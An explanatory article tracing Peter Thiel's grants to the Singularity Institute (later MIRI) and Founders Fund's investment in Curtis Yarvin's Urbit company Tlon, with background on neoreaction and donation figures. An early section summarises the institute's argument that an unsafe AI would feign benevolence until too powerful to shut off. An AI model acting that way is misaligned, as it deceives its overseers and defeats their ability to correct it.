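# Technology investors who funded both early AI-risk organisations and neoreactionary projects

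## The institute, the movement and the kinds of money

Peter Thiel is an American technology investor who co-founded the payments company PayPal and invested early in Facebook. His private foundation gave $1,627,000 to the Singularity Institute, the first organisation devoted to the dangers of superintelligent AI. His venture capital firm invested in Tlon, the software company of Curtis Yarvin, a programmer whose blog started the anti-democratic movement known as neoreaction. Researchers who study the far right have asked what connects the two, including Murdoch (2018) in *Silicon Valley's Dark Enlightenment?*, an article for the British anti-racist group Hope not Hate. The answer depends on what each circle believed and on whether it received a donation or an investment.

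### The Singularity Institute and AI risk

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence began in 2000 as a small nonprofit built around the ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist. Yudkowsky later founded the blog LessWrong, and the readers of his writing on reasoning and AI formed a community known as the "rationalists". In January 2013 the institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. It had just sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, an unrelated organisation, and MIRI (2013) said the new name was meant to stop people confusing the two.

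"Singularity" meant several things in those years. The novelist Vernor Vinge coined the word for a point past which nobody can predict events, because minds smarter than ours will shape them. Vinge (1993) expected that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon after. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the word for the steep part of a curve of accelerating technology and, according to a UC Riverside account of his views, dated it to about 2045. A third meaning goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine clever enough to improve its own design would set off an "intelligence explosion".

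Yudkowsky held the third view and disliked hearing it confused with the others. In a September 2007 post for MIRI, he pointed out that the three ideas conflict in their strong forms. Anyone who extends Kurzweil's curve past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI must make a prediction that Vinge thought impossible and assume slower progress than Good's feedback loop would produce. Yudkowsky compared the loop to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, *k* further improvements of similar size, the total, including the first, is 1 + *k* + *k*² + … When *k* is below 1, the total is finite, 1/(1 − *k*), and the process dies out. When *k* is above 1, the process grows until it meets a physical limit.

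*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) set out the danger that concerned the institute. It argued that an AI trying to maximise almost any goal would have a use for energy and matter, some of which people need to stay alive. A superintelligent system could therefore wipe out humanity through indifference rather than rebellion. Observing its behaviour would not reliably reveal the danger, because an unsafe AI has good reason to act benevolently until it is too powerful for anyone to switch off. If an intelligence explosion happened quickly, researchers would have no time to devise safeguards once it had started. This is roughly what "AI risk" meant in the 2000s to the few people who used the phrase.

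Yudkowsky's remedy was to build the right AI first. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, his 2001 design study, called an AI "Friendly" if it had at least human-level intelligence and benevolent goals. The later statement of 2010 illustrates the hope behind this with Gandhi. He would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want people to die. An AI that foresees the effects of rewriting itself should likewise protect its original goals, so the choice of those goals matters a great deal.

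On its tax forms for 2000 to 2006, the institute stated its mission as creating a Friendly, self-improving AI, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. A donor around 2005 was therefore funding a proposal to build such an AI safely before someone else built one carelessly. Even in 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues doubted that a treaty restricting AI could be enforced, given how much everyone stood to gain from the technology. An investor who disliked regulation would have found little to object to in these positions.

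### Yarvin and neoreaction

Curtis Yarvin, born in 1973, left a computer science doctorate at Berkeley to work at a technology company. In 2002 he started work on Urbit, software meant to give each user a personal server, and in 2013 he co-founded Tlon to develop it. In 2007 he began writing about politics on a blog, *Unqualified Reservations*, under the pen name Mencius Moldbug. The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin's Cranky Yearnings* notes that he had previously been a prolific commenter on Overcoming Bias, the forerunner of LessWrong. He and Yudkowsky's readers were therefore using the same comment section years before they shared a funder.

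Yarvin's first post, "A formalist manifesto", starts with the problem of violence. According to emptywheel's *Introduction to Yarvin's Formalism* (2025), he holds that violence comes from conflict combined with uncertainty, because people have no reason to fight if they all know who would win. His solution is to write down who actually holds power and treat that power as property.

Four months later, he turned this into a design for government in Unqualified Reservations' *Against political freedom* (2007). He called it neocameralism, after the administrative doctrine of Frederick the Great's Prussia. In his words, "a state is a business which owns a country". Investors would hold tradable shares, each carrying one vote, and elect a board that hires and fires the managers. The state's residents would be its customers.

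Yarvin's example is a state funded by a property tax. Each owner declares a price for each property, pays tax on it, and must sell to anyone who offers that price. Setting the price too high raises the owner's tax, while setting it too low risks a forced sale. Because the tax rate is fixed by contract, the state can earn more only by making its territory more valuable, and Yarvin concludes that its managers would avoid anything that made the place worse to live in. Residents would keep personal freedoms, including those concerning medicine, finance and whom to associate with, but lose political ones. There would be no elections or parties, though the government might provide a comment box.

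In *Patchwork*, Moldbug (2008) expanded this single state into a world of small, competing city-states with few barriers to the movement of people or capital. In this scheme, competition takes the place of democratic voting, because residents who dislike the management can leave.

An obvious objection is that shareholders control an ordinary company only because a government enforces the contract, and a sovereign company has no government above it. The rationalist writer Scott Alexander raises this objection in *Moldbug Sold Out*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, but also records Yarvin's early reply. Every weapon in the country would need a cryptographic code to fire, and the directors would hold a master key, so they could disarm the soldiers of a chief executive who defied them. Alexander complains that Yarvin has since abandoned such safeguards and supported Donald Trump, who has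 adopted none of them. This change matters for interpreting the funding record, because an investor who encountered Yarvin's ideas in 2013 encountered the elaborate early version, with its board and its warnings against right-wing populism.

Other writers turned Yarvin's blog into a movement. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Land arranged the posts into a system and named it the Dark Enlightenment. Neoreactionaries oppose what Yarvin calls the Cathedral, meaning journalism and academia, which he sees as acting together as an unofficial state church. Their hostility to equality extends to race. Yarvin has argued that white people have inherently higher IQs than black people, and the journalist Park MacDougald, quoted by Murdoch, observed that even neoreactionaries who are not white supremacists lean towards a belief in inherited differences that "bleeds easily into outright racism".

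Neoreaction is the anti-democratic and anti-egalitarian current that began with Yarvin's blog in 2007. Its adherents want states run like companies under a single executive. The term "reactionary-adjacent" describes projects that border on neoreaction without clearly belonging to it. A writer for The Seasteading Institute, which promotes self-governing settlements at sea, quoted Yarvin on a joint-stock republic with fascination but insisted that Yarvin's world "is not the world as I see it".

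### Thiel's four purses

Thiel's politics are libertarian in origin. He founded a conservative newspaper, *The Stanford Review*, as a student in 1987, and wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. In lectures at Stanford in 2012, according to notes by his student Blake Masters, he compared a start-up to a monarchy, though he said its king-like founder "remains far from all-powerful". Murdoch finds the parallel with neocameralism substantial. However, Thiel was talking about companies, and many people who like strong founders do not want to abolish elections.

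Thiel spends money in at least four ways, and accounts of his influence often don't distinguish between them. For instance, The Bulwark attributes Tlon's seed money to Thiel himself, while Murdoch attributes it to Thiel's venture capital firm. The two descriptions imply different decisions, made by different people for different reasons.

MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page lists the Thiel Foundation, a private charitable foundation, among the donors that have each given at least $500,000. A foundation receives no shares or repayment for a grant. Thiel gets a tax deduction when he puts money into the foundation, whichever charity later receives it. He may also get thanks, a chance to be heard and interesting company. Because a grant brings no profit, it is fairly good evidence that the donor wanted the work to exist, but weaker evidence that he accepted the recipient's reasons for doing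 it. American foundations must list their grants in public tax returns, so this kind of funding is the best documented.

The same foundation runs the Thiel Fellowship, which at its start paid young people $100,000 over two years to skip or leave university and build something. The foundation takes no stake in what they build. The fellowship backs individuals, often teenagers, and the selectors may know very little about their politics or not care.

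Founders Fund, the venture capital firm Thiel co-founded in 2005, invests its partners' and clients' money for profit. When it buys shares in a start-up, it sometimes also gets a say in running the company. Most such investments return little, and the firm relies on a few enormous successes to pay for the rest, so its partners will back an odd founder with an odd product if the possible gain is large enough. A share purchase shows that the partners saw a chance of profit and that the founder's reputation did not put them off, but not necessarily that they agreed with him. The purchase is also not Thiel's decision alone, since he has partners, and they owe a duty to their clients.

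Thiel can also use his personal fortune to make gifts, buy shares in his own name or pay for dinners. No law requires him to disclose most of these transactions. Public knowledge of them is incomplete and comes from journalists, leaked messages and the recollections of people who were there. A personal payment is better evidence of a relationship than a fund's investment, but its existence and size are usually harder to confirm.

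Political donations are the most openly ideological of the four kinds of money. A charitable foundation may not support candidates, so the money usually comes from the donor personally. Federal law caps a gift to a candidate at a few thousand dollars per election. Since court rulings in 2010, donors have also been able to give unlimited sums to super PACs, committees that campaign for a candidate without coordinating with him. Federal candidates and committees must report their larger donors by name. The donor gets a better chance of the result he wants, and often access to the winner. His donation is still limited evidence of his beliefs, because he chooses from a short list of candidates and may simply like the opponent less. It is also ironic to treat such donations as evidence of neoreactionary belief, because in the early posts that Alexander quotes, Yarvin told true reactionaries to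 give up every attempt to influence the government, including campaign contributions and grantwriting.

### Three claims and a definition

People who bring up Thiel's double funding may be asserting any of three things.

The common-funder claim is that the Singularity Institute and neoreaction received money from the same source. Records can settle it, because it requires only one documented payment to each. The claim implies nothing about why anyone paid.

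The common-interest claim is that the same thing attracted the funder to both projects. Because this is a claim about one investor's motives, the best evidence is what he said about the two projects and whether they fit a pattern in the rest of his giving. The attraction could be something as general as a taste for eccentric founders or impatience with established institutions. Murdoch offers a more specific version, in which a libertarianism already widespread in the technology world explains most of the overlap between that world and neoreaction.

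The common-ideology claim is that the two movements agree on political or moral aims. Such ideological affinity is distinct from acquaintance, shared interests or a shared funder, so the movements' own writings are more direct evidence of it than their funding. For example, Yudkowsky and colleagues treat the change in moral values since 1800 as progress, and warn that an AI given the values of 1800 might now be fighting to restore slavery. Neoreactionaries, by MacDougald's account, all reject the belief in historical progress. Murdoch reports that in LessWrong's 2016 reader survey, 28 of 3,060 respondents identified as neoreactionary. The writings and the survey have no bearing on who funded whom, but both count against the common-ideology claim. Neither is conclusive, since a paper on AI design is not a political programme and a blog's readers are not the institute's staff.

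A common patron is a person or fund with documented payments to at least one AI-risk organisation and at least one neoreactionary project or figure. An AI-risk organisation is a body whose stated purpose is to reduce the danger that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. Tlon counts as a neoreactionary project because Yarvin co-founded it, regardless of how one views the politics of its software. A payment through a foundation or firm counts towards the person behind it only if the foundation or firm is named, so that a partnership's investment is not mistaken for a private gift. Buying shares in an ordinary AI company, reading Yarvin or hosting him for dinner does not make someone a common patron.

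## Peter Thiel's grants to the Singularity Institute

The Singularity Institute was more than five years old when it first received money from Thiel. Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it with Yudkowsky on July 27, 2000 and paid its first bills. According to Timelines, it started taking donations in April 2001, once it had tax-exempt status, and it stayed very small. The grants it reported for 2002, 2003 and 2004 all went to Yudkowsky for his work on AI.

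By then the institute's purpose had already changed. The founders had wanted superhuman AI to arrive sooner. In January 2000 Yudkowsky posted *The Plan to Singularity* to several mailing lists, but by September he had marked large parts of it obsolete, partly because his strategy for AI had shifted. He was coming to see that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. By the time he published *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001, eleven months after the founding, safety came ahead of speed. The institute still intended to build AI. A month later it launched Flare, a programming language meant to help create a superhuman mind, and did not cancel the project until 2003.

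### The first gifts and the Summits

Thiel met Yudkowsky in 2005 at a dinner held by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology and other future technologies. Keach Hagey describes the meeting in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Singularity Institute had moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, which brought it much closer to wealthy people like Thiel.

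Thiel's support began with the "Singularity Challenge", a drive that the institute opened on December 20, 2005. He promised to match other people's donations dollar for dollar, up to $100,000. He joined the institute's board of advisers on February 13, 2006, and the drive closed six days later with the full amount matched.

It is unclear whether Thiel or his new foundation paid for this first match. Fortune's *Peter Thiel's Contrarian Strategy* (2014) dates the foundation to 2006, but ProPublica's *The Thiel Foundation* lists a tax return for 2005. The source of the money makes little difference to whether Thiel counts as a patron, but it means the foundation's lifetime total may leave out his earliest gifts.

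In May 2006 the institute held the first Singularity Summit, a one-day conference at Stanford University. According to Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, Thiel took part in it and in the 2011 Summit in New York. The Summit became the institute's most visible activity. The 2012 speakers included Ray Kurzweil and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker, according to MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012). On the eve of the second Summit, in September 2007, Thiel hosted about 100 people from the technology world for wine at his San Francisco townhouse.

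The Summits also brought in money. For 2012, the institute reported $295,086 in "program services" revenue, which includes fees such as conference tickets. For 2013, after it had sold the Summit, it reported $1,203. These figures come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a summary of the institute's annual tax returns (Forms 990).

The second matching drive, in May 2007, had a $400,000 challenge fund, four times the size of the first. Thiel probably put up only part of it, although Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) described the challenge as "backed by" him. The institute's own announcement, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*, thanks its "matching fund donors" in the plural, and Live Forever Club puts Thiel's part at half. He therefore probably paid at most $200,000.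 He may have paid less, since supporters later recalled that the drive fell well short of its target, and one of them put the sum raised at around $270,000.

### What Thiel thought he was paying for

The best evidence of Thiel's motives is an interview he gave between sessions of the 2007 Summit to Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, which published it as *'Technology Is at the Center'*. Asked why he supported the institute, Thiel called it "a group of really smart people working on an important problem". He said he generally looked for work that would benefit everyone but that no market would pay for, because the benefits were spread thin and might take 20, 30 or 40 years to arrive. In his view, companies could not wait that long, and governments and universities held back because such work was too unconventional or fitted no political agenda. Thiel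 thought this might be the only part of philanthropy that was short of money.

That rule doesn't mention AI or depend on a view about democracy, and Thiel applied it more generously to other causes. In 2006 he pledged a $3.5 million matching grant to the Methuselah Foundation for research against ageing. That was 35 times his first match for the Singularity Institute and more than twice what his foundation gave the institute in total.

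Thiel's politics came out more clearly when Bailey asked about Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had proposed that humanity give up AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology because they were too dangerous. Thiel accepted that the dangers were real, but he worried more about regulators than researchers. He argued that if virtuous people abandoned these technologies, evil people would develop them, and that only a totalitarian world state could stop everyone at once. He wanted to "hit the accelerator really hard" so that free countries got there first.

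The institute shared Thiel's doubts about a worldwide ban and his wish for good people to develop AI first. They differed on speed. Going faster leaves less time to get an AI's goals right, and free countries are as capable as dictatorships of getting them wrong. Thiel talked about who would control the technology but said little about whether it could be controlled.

Thiel was also vaguer than the institute about what the Singularity was. He described it as change so fast that nobody can extrapolate past it, and thought it might come through computers, biotechnology, enhanced human brains or nanotechnology. When Bailey pointed out that the institute meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, Thiel replied that there were "a whole slew of versions". He declined to put a probability on any of them. He said that people in the early twentieth century could not have given odds on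 a communist revolution either, but would have done well to worry about one.

Thiel's warmth in the interview is weak evidence of his views, because he was speaking to a sympathetic magazine at the Singularity Institute's own conference, where a donor would be unlikely to voice doubts. His disagreements are stronger evidence, because he had no reason to invent them. He was funding clever people and a neglected subject, but he did not accept their whole argument.

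In 2014, Fortune portrayed Thiel as a donor who crafts his gifts to make a point. A speaker's biography from around 2012, issued by SMU, a university in Dallas, says his foundation promotes "freedom in all its forms". It then names the Singularity Institute's AI research along with the Human Rights Foundation, the Committee to Protect Journalists and The Seasteading Institute. The biography doesn't mention the danger of AI, so a reader would take the institute for an AI laboratory.

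### From one patron among few to one among many

The institute was unstable in these years. In 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, more than Thiel's first match. Its stated mission also changed, and Thiel funded it under each version. In 2007 it aimed to develop a safe, self-modifying AI and to build up a research community. In 2010 it added the broader aim of improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology. By 2013 its purpose was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and it would build such an intelligence itself "as necessary".

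His next known offer came in late 2010 at an event called "Breakthrough Philanthropy", where he presented eight unusual nonprofits to wealthy guests, among them the Singularity Institute and The Seasteading Institute. His foundation would match each guest's gifts, up to $1,000 per organisation, until New Year's Day. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* estimated that 200 people attended, which would have committed Thiel to $1.6 million if every guest had given the maximum to all eight groups, including $200,000 for the Singularity Institute. The real figure was almost certainly lower, since it is unlikely that every guest gave that much.

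About two weeks before that deadline, Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans took over the institute's own winter drive, offering to match $125,000 between them. Tallinn was an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype, and Evans was a long-standing donor.

Thiel matched donations again in the institute's winter 2013 fundraiser, up to a cap of $250,000. He added one dollar for each dollar of ordinary gifts and three for each dollar from "new large donors", who had previously given less than $5,000 in total and now gave at least that much. The institute, by then renamed MIRI, had said it did not expect to reach the cap unless many people used the higher rate, but it reached the cap three weeks early. MIRI (2013) credited the final gift to Patrick LaVictoire, who said the money came from his "altruism tip jar". Other donors must have given between about $83,000 and $250,000 to release all of Thiel's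 money, depending on how many qualified for the higher rate.

A year later, MIRI announced simpler terms in its *2014 Winter Matching Challenge* (2014). Thiel had pledged $150,000 unconditionally and a further $100,000 if other donors matched it by January 10, 2015, which they did. The unconditional pledge is a better sign of support than the matches, because a match that nobody takes up costs the donor nothing.

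The 2014 pledge is the last from Thiel on record, but his last payment is harder to date. In its *Return of Private Foundation* (2015), the Form 990-PF tax filing for calendar year 2014, the Thiel Foundation reported a $250,000 payment to MIRI and described it only as a "general grant". The payment could have settled either the 2013 match or the 2014 pledge, since both were for $250,000.

Thiel's foundation promised its last grant to the institute in December 2014 and probably paid it in 2015. The foundation's 2014 payment could have settled that pledge, but it seems more likely to have settled the match that donors had completed in the last days of 2013. The 2014 drive was due to run into January, and the foundation often promised money in one year and paid it in another. It owed about $2.4 million in unpaid grants at the start of 2014 and $2.2 million at the end. Timelines also lists Thiel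 as a funder of the institute until 2015.

Thiel's foundation was not running out of money when he stopped the grants. Its charitable spending was $9.4 million in 2015 and $9.7 million in 2016, according to ProPublica, close to the average of the previous three years. Thiel later gave his own reasons for turning away from these people. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* reported, from recordings of a 2025 lecture, that he named Yudkowsky as the sort of person the Antichrist would be.

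### How much of the institute's money was his

The table compares the known sums from Thiel with the institute's total revenue. ProPublica's revenue figures begin in 2010. A dash means that no figure is known, and the table omits 2008 and 2009 because it would have no figures for those years.

| Year | Money from Thiel | Institute's revenue | Thiel's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $100,000 match, opened in December 2005 | – | – |
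| 2007 | up to $200,000, half of a larger match | – | – |
| 2010 | "Breakthrough Philanthropy" match, at most about $200,000 | $914,898 | at most 22% |
| 2011 | – | $946,356 | – |
| 2012 | – | $1,633,946 | – |
| 2013 | $250,000 match, paid in 2013 or 2014 | $1,722,383 | up to 15% |
| 2014 | $250,000 paid; a further pledge of $250,000 in December | $1,127,845 | 22%, or more if MIRI booked the December pledge at once |
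| 2015 | up to $250,000, if the December pledge was still unpaid | $1,659,357 | up to 15% |

Combining the last three years, 2013 to 2015, removes the uncertainty about timing. Thiel's final two pledges totalled $500,000 and the institute's revenue over that period was about $4.5 million, so he supplied about 11% of it.

The named drives do not account for all of Thiel's giving. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated on April 30, 2026, lists $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation. The two early matches and the two late pledges add up to $800,000 at most. Even if every guest at the 2010 event had given the full $1,000, more than $600,000 would remain. He must have given that money outside the public drives, most likely between 2008 and 2012. His share of the institute's income was probably higher in those years than the 11% of the final three years.

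Thiel's foundation supplied roughly 15% of the institute's revenue from 2006 to 2015, giving $1,627,000 out of about $10.5 million. The revenue total combines the $8.0 million the institute took in from 2010 to 2015 with an estimate for the four earlier years, which assumes that income from 2006 to 2008 was similar to the roughly $627,000 in gifts and conference income in 2009. Dividing the foundation's gifts by the 2010–2015 revenue alone gives 20%, which is too high because some of the gifts came earlier. The 15% estimate could be off by several points, and it would rise if Thiel made personal gifts that the list leaves out or if the institute's early income was lower than assumed. This is a large share for one donor to provide over a decade, though most of the institute's money came from other sources.

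The Thiel Foundation's donations are a much smaller share of the institute's all-time funding. They make up 4% of the about $40 million from named donors on MIRI's list. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that first funded the institute in 2016, after Thiel had stopped, is listed at $15,925,143, nearly ten times the Thiel Foundation's total. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has given $5,411,216. Tallinn has given $1,631,447, which exceeds the Thiel Foundation's total by less than $5,000.

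MIRI's list separates recent contributors from past ones. The totals for recent contributors, including Open Philanthropy, Buterin and Tallinn, can include matching money that their gifts attracted from others. MIRI does not say this about past contributors, who include the Thiel Foundation, so comparing the totals may somewhat overstate the newer donors' relative contributions. The list also covers only donors who gave at least $5,000 and wanted to be thanked publicly.

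That second condition excludes some very large gifts. MIRI's financial information page lists an anonymous Ethereum investor, who gave in 2018 and 2021, first among its largest donors, and mentions two more anonymous investors, from 2017 and 2026. Adding only the 2021 gift, worth $15,592,829, to the named donors' total brings the Thiel Foundation's share below 3%.

The institute's reported revenue provides a check that doesn't rely on the list. It totalled $65.5 million from 2010 to 2024, and $1,627,000 is 2.5% of that. Including income from earlier years would lower the percentage slightly.

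Thiel was one of the institute's most important early funders, though nearly all its money came from elsewhere. The 15% and 2.5% figures differ because 88% of the revenue since 2010 came in after 2015. The higher figure is the relevant one for judging Thiel's influence on what the institute became, because the institute could not have received Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant if it had closed in 2008. But nobody can show that it would have closed without him, and by January 2014 it had other options. That month Jed McCaleb, who created the digital currency Ripple, gave it $500,000 worth of that currency, as much as Thiel's last two pledges combined.

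### Leverage Research and the Effective Altruism Summit

Thiel also funded Leverage Research, an Oakland nonprofit that studied psychology and social change, for several years. Leverage belonged to the same social circle as MIRI, although it was not an AI-risk organisation. In 2013 it helped MIRI hold a San Francisco launch party for *Our Final Invention*, a book about the dangers of AI. In 2014 the Thiel Foundation paid Leverage $400,000, considerably more than it paid MIRI.

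In 2013 Thiel also spoke at the first Effective Altruism Summit. Effective altruists try to use evidence and arithmetic to work out where a donation or a career will do the most good, and many later took up AI risk as a cause. His appearance suggests that he was still on friendly terms with these people in the middle of his last run of grants, though it is not evidence of any further funding.

In 2014, MIRI and Leverage together received $650,000, or 8% of the $7,964,804 that the foundation paid out. The SENS Foundation, which works on ageing, got $600,000. Newbigin House of Studies, a Christian institution in San Francisco, got $500,000, twice MIRI's grant. The foundation also gave $200,000 to the Human Rights Foundation, $100,000 to the Ayn Rand Institute, small payments to scholars and churches interested in the French thinker René Girard, and start-up money to a company that hoped to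 grow bone. The grants show no obvious single ideology. They are closer to the preference Thiel had described to Bailey in 2007 for causes that respectable donors ignored, with some religion and libertarianism mixed in.

### What the money led to

Most of Thiel's grants were for general support, so no particular paper or workshop can be traced to him. His earlier grants came when the institute spent much of its effort on conferences, blogging and visitors. In December 2012 MIRI announced that a much larger share of its funds would go to research. It held three research workshops in the months before the 2013 drive, and before the 2014 drive it finished a paper on "corrigibility", the problem of building an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. Thiel's last pledges helped to continue this work.

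The conferences may have mattered more than the papers. According to Timelines, the Summit played a key part in getting the physicist Max Tegmark interested in AI risk, and so in the 2014 creation of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the subject. Tallinn, who co-founded the institute and another organisation at Cambridge, has named MIRI as a key source of his views on AI. Both men met the ideas through an organisation that Thiel was helping to keep open, though neither needed Thiel's permission or money to reach his conclusions.

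The best-known result of the grants was Thiel's investment in DeepMind, a London start-up that aimed to build general AI. According to Hagey, Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to its founders in 2010, and Thiel invested $2.25 million. Google bought the company in 2014. The Spectator's Sam Alton also credits Yudkowsky with helping to connect DeepMind's founders with their first funder, and adds that Altman has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI.

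The investment was larger than all the Thiel Foundation's grants to the Singularity Institute combined. It funded people who were building the technology, while the grants funded people who worried about it. Thiel may not have seen a conflict, since funding both is consistent with the view that AI should be developed quickly by decent people. The investment was much more awkward for Yudkowsky. His institute had argued that AI developers should solve the problem of goals first, and he had now helped to finance some of the most capable developers in the world.

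The effects of Thiel's fellowship for young people were even harder to predict. Its 2014 recipients included Christopher Olah, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Vitalik Buterin, a 20-year-old from Toronto. The foundation paid Buterin $29,167 that year, and he has since given MIRI more than three times as much as the Thiel Foundation did.

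## Venture money for Curtis Yarvin's company, and Thiel's personal ties to him

Another early Thiel Fellow, John Burnham, co-founded Tlon with Curtis Yarvin in 2013. Burnham reportedly spent his fellowship money on other projects, but Founders Fund, Thiel's venture capital firm, bought shares in Tlon. Thiel and Yarvin also became friends, and Yarvin says they watched the 2016 election together. Their friendship is harder to prove than the investment, but it is better evidence of what Thiel believes.

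### How Urbit works

On the ordinary web, companies such as Google and Facebook store people's messages and photographs on their own computers. Urbit gives each user a virtual computer that stores her data, runs her programs and communicates directly with other users' computers. Yarvin rebuilt almost all of the underlying software. Urbit has its own programming languages (Nock and Hoon), operating system (Arvo) and identity system (Azimuth), according to CoinDesk (2024). Azimuth uses the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls, to record who owns each Urbit address.

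Yarvin wanted to finish the core of the system eventually and then stop changing it. Its version numbers therefore count down, like temperatures on the Kelvin scale, and development stops at zero. A release in November 2024 was numbered 411. Smith and Burrows (2021), in *Software, Sovereignty and the Post-Neoliberal Politics of Exit*, put the whole system at 50,000 lines of code, very few for a system meant to replace so much.

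An Urbit address is both a user name and a piece of property, and its rank depends on the length of its number. Excluding those used by higher ranks, there are 256 eight-bit numbers for galaxies, 65,280 sixteen-bit numbers for stars, and about 4.29 billion thirty-two-bit numbers for planets, the rank for ordinary users. Each galaxy can issue 255 stars, and each star can issue 65,535 planets. The software turns each number into a pronounceable name, such as ~fodrex-malmev for the CoinDesk reporter's planet. Anyone can generate a comet, a far longer address, for free, but comets have the lowest rank.

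Addresses are deliberately scarce. One that costs money and builds up a reputation is too valuable to waste on spam. The scarcity also gives the people at the top something to sell. In June 2016 Tlon sold blocks of addresses to early users for more than $200,000, according to The Verge's *Alt-right darling Mencius Moldbug wanted to destroy democracy*. The blocks sold out in about four hours. A newcomer who wants a planet has to buy one or know someone who can provide it. Compact's *The Dream of Digital Homesteading* says its writer got one as a gift from somebody with connections to Tlon.

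Smith and Burrows report who owns the galaxies, from which everything below them descends. The numbers in the last column are approximate, except those for employees.

| Owner | Share of galaxies | Number, out of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Tlon | 37% | 95 |
| Urbit.org | 19% | 49 |
| Tlon employees | 15% | 40, of which Yarvin had 24 |
| Donors and contributors | 14% | 36 |
| Outside investors in Tlon | 13% | 33 |

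Tlon and its employees together held a narrow majority of the galaxies, and Yarvin alone held about 9%. The outside investors could profit in two ways, because they owned part of the network as well as part of the company. Smith and Burrows do not break down the investors' galaxies by firm, so Founders Fund could have held anywhere from none to all 33.

### Whether the software carries his politics

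Smith and Burrows doubt that Yarvin kept his programming separate from his politics. The early designs support this view. The Verge describes one sketch in which Yarvin divided users into lords, dukes and earls. He called himself the prince and reserved 32 duchies for himself, on the grounds that he had worked on the project for eight years without pay. In 2010 he described the structure as "digital feudalism".

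Urbit later replaced the titles with galaxies, stars and planets, but some of the thinking survived. Under Yarvin's formalism, people would write down who holds power and treat that power as property. Urbit's constitution likewise treats ownership of an address as a fact, whether or not the owner earned it. Patchwork, his plan for a world of small competing states, lets unhappy residents leave but gives them no vote. On Urbit, a user who dislikes the star above her planet can move to another star, but she must have one.

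Smith and Burrows describe a constitution for Urbit with a senate of galaxies, a congress of stars and an assembly of planets, modelled on Roman and Anglo-American history, so their conclusion that leaving is the only freedom on Urbit is too strong. The assembly may not have counted for much while one company and its staff held most of the senate, but Patchwork has no assembly. Changing stars on Urbit is also much easier than emigrating, which may mean losing one's home, job and the company of friends. Compact's *The Rise and Fall of Urbit* explains that users who change stars can take their data with them.

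Yarvin has argued that Urbit applies the reverse of his politics. He told The Verge by email that the real world is a badly run republic that needs an efficient monarchy, while the internet is a cluster of despotic corporate monarchies that needs a republic. Tlon's chief executive, Galen Wolfe-Pauly, also compared Facebook and Google to monarchies. Both men had a commercial interest in making this argument, but many users seem to have wanted Urbit for the same reason. *The Rise and Fall of Urbit* describes how its writer had felt like a serf on the big platforms and hoped for something more equal. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web and isn't considered a monarchist, has been working on Solid, another system that gives people control of their own data.

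On balance, Yarvin built some of his ideas about property and exit into Urbit, but its main purpose, providing a personal server, does not depend on them. People could like Urbit because they share his politics or because they value privacy. The Verge found a Reddit user who had told Yarvin that they tried Urbit because they supported his "social-political goals".

Two other arguments imply that Urbit is political whatever its rules are. Smith and Burrows borrow the word "hyperstition" from the philosopher Nick Land, who uses it to mean fictions that help bring about what they describe. Tlon takes its name from a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a secret society writes an encyclopaedia of an imaginary world, which starts to replace the real one. On this view, Urbit can spread Yarvin's politics even if it never works well, by getting people used to the idea of abandoning existing institutions.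 A weakness of this theory is that neither the success nor the failure of the software would count against it.

The second argument, about money, comes from an essay by a critic named Tseng for Distributed Web of Care, a project on the ethics of decentralised networks. Tseng points out that early support for PayPal and Facebook helped make Thiel rich, and that he then used his wealth and influence to build Palantir, whose software helps the American government with surveillance and deportation. Tseng fears that Urbit's supporters could be giving its creator similar wealth and influence. This worry is reasonable for any founder with alarming views, but it only comes true if the company makes a lot of money.

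### The $1.1 million

Tlon first raised money from investors in 2013. Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz, another Silicon Valley venture capital firm, are usually said to have invested $1.1 million. That figure comes from *Live Work Work Work Die*, a 2018 book by the journalist Corey Pein. Yarvin puts the round at $1.5 million in his farewell post on the Urbit website. Both figures could be right if smaller investors supplied the remaining $400,000.

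Wolfe-Pauly confirmed Founders Fund's investment to The Verge in February 2017 but declined to give amounts, and the split between the two firms is not public. The investments are not in dispute, and Black's *The Far-Right Guru Who Has Befriended Silicon Valley's Extreme Factions* also lists both firms as backers of Yarvin's work.

A million dollars is a small investment for firms of this size, and Tlon still had only five people in 2017. A clean replacement for the internet would probably fail, but would be worth an enormous amount if it succeeded. Yarvin also writes that Tlon turned down an offer from Y Combinator, a programme that invests in new companies and trains their founders. Y Combinator had no known interest in neoreaction, so its offer suggests that an investor could like the company for commercial reasons alone.

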